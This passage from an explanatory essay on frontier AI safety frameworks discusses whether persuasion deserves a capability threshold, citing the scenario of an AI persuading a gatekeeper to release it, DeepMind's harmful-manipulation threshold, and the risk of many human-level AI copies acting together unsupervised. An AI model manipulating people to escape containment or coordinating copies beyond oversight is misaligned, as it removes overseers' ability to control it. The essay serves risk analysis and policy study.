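Persuasion fits those criteria badly. Its effects usually build up over many conversations, other people can argue back, and it is hard to trace a particular death or loss to a change of opinion. Later experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues partly support the decision, since most of the AI's effect had disappeared when they contacted participants again. But these reasons apply better to mass influence than to the gatekeeper in Bostrom's table. A gatekeeper persuaded to let an AI out can cause sudden, irreversible harm, even if they change their mind soon afterward.

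Google DeepMind, by contrast, decided that persuasion needed a threshold. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation to its own *Frontier Safety Framework*, with a threshold for models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations.

Separate thresholds work best against the dangers in Sotala's argument, where one ability is enough for a catastrophe, and less well against combinations. The AI in Karnofsky's argument is no better than a skilled person at anything, so it would not reach a threshold that required superhuman hacking or research, however many copies its owner ran. To cover that case, a developer would also have to test what large groups of copies can do together and limit how many can run without supervision.
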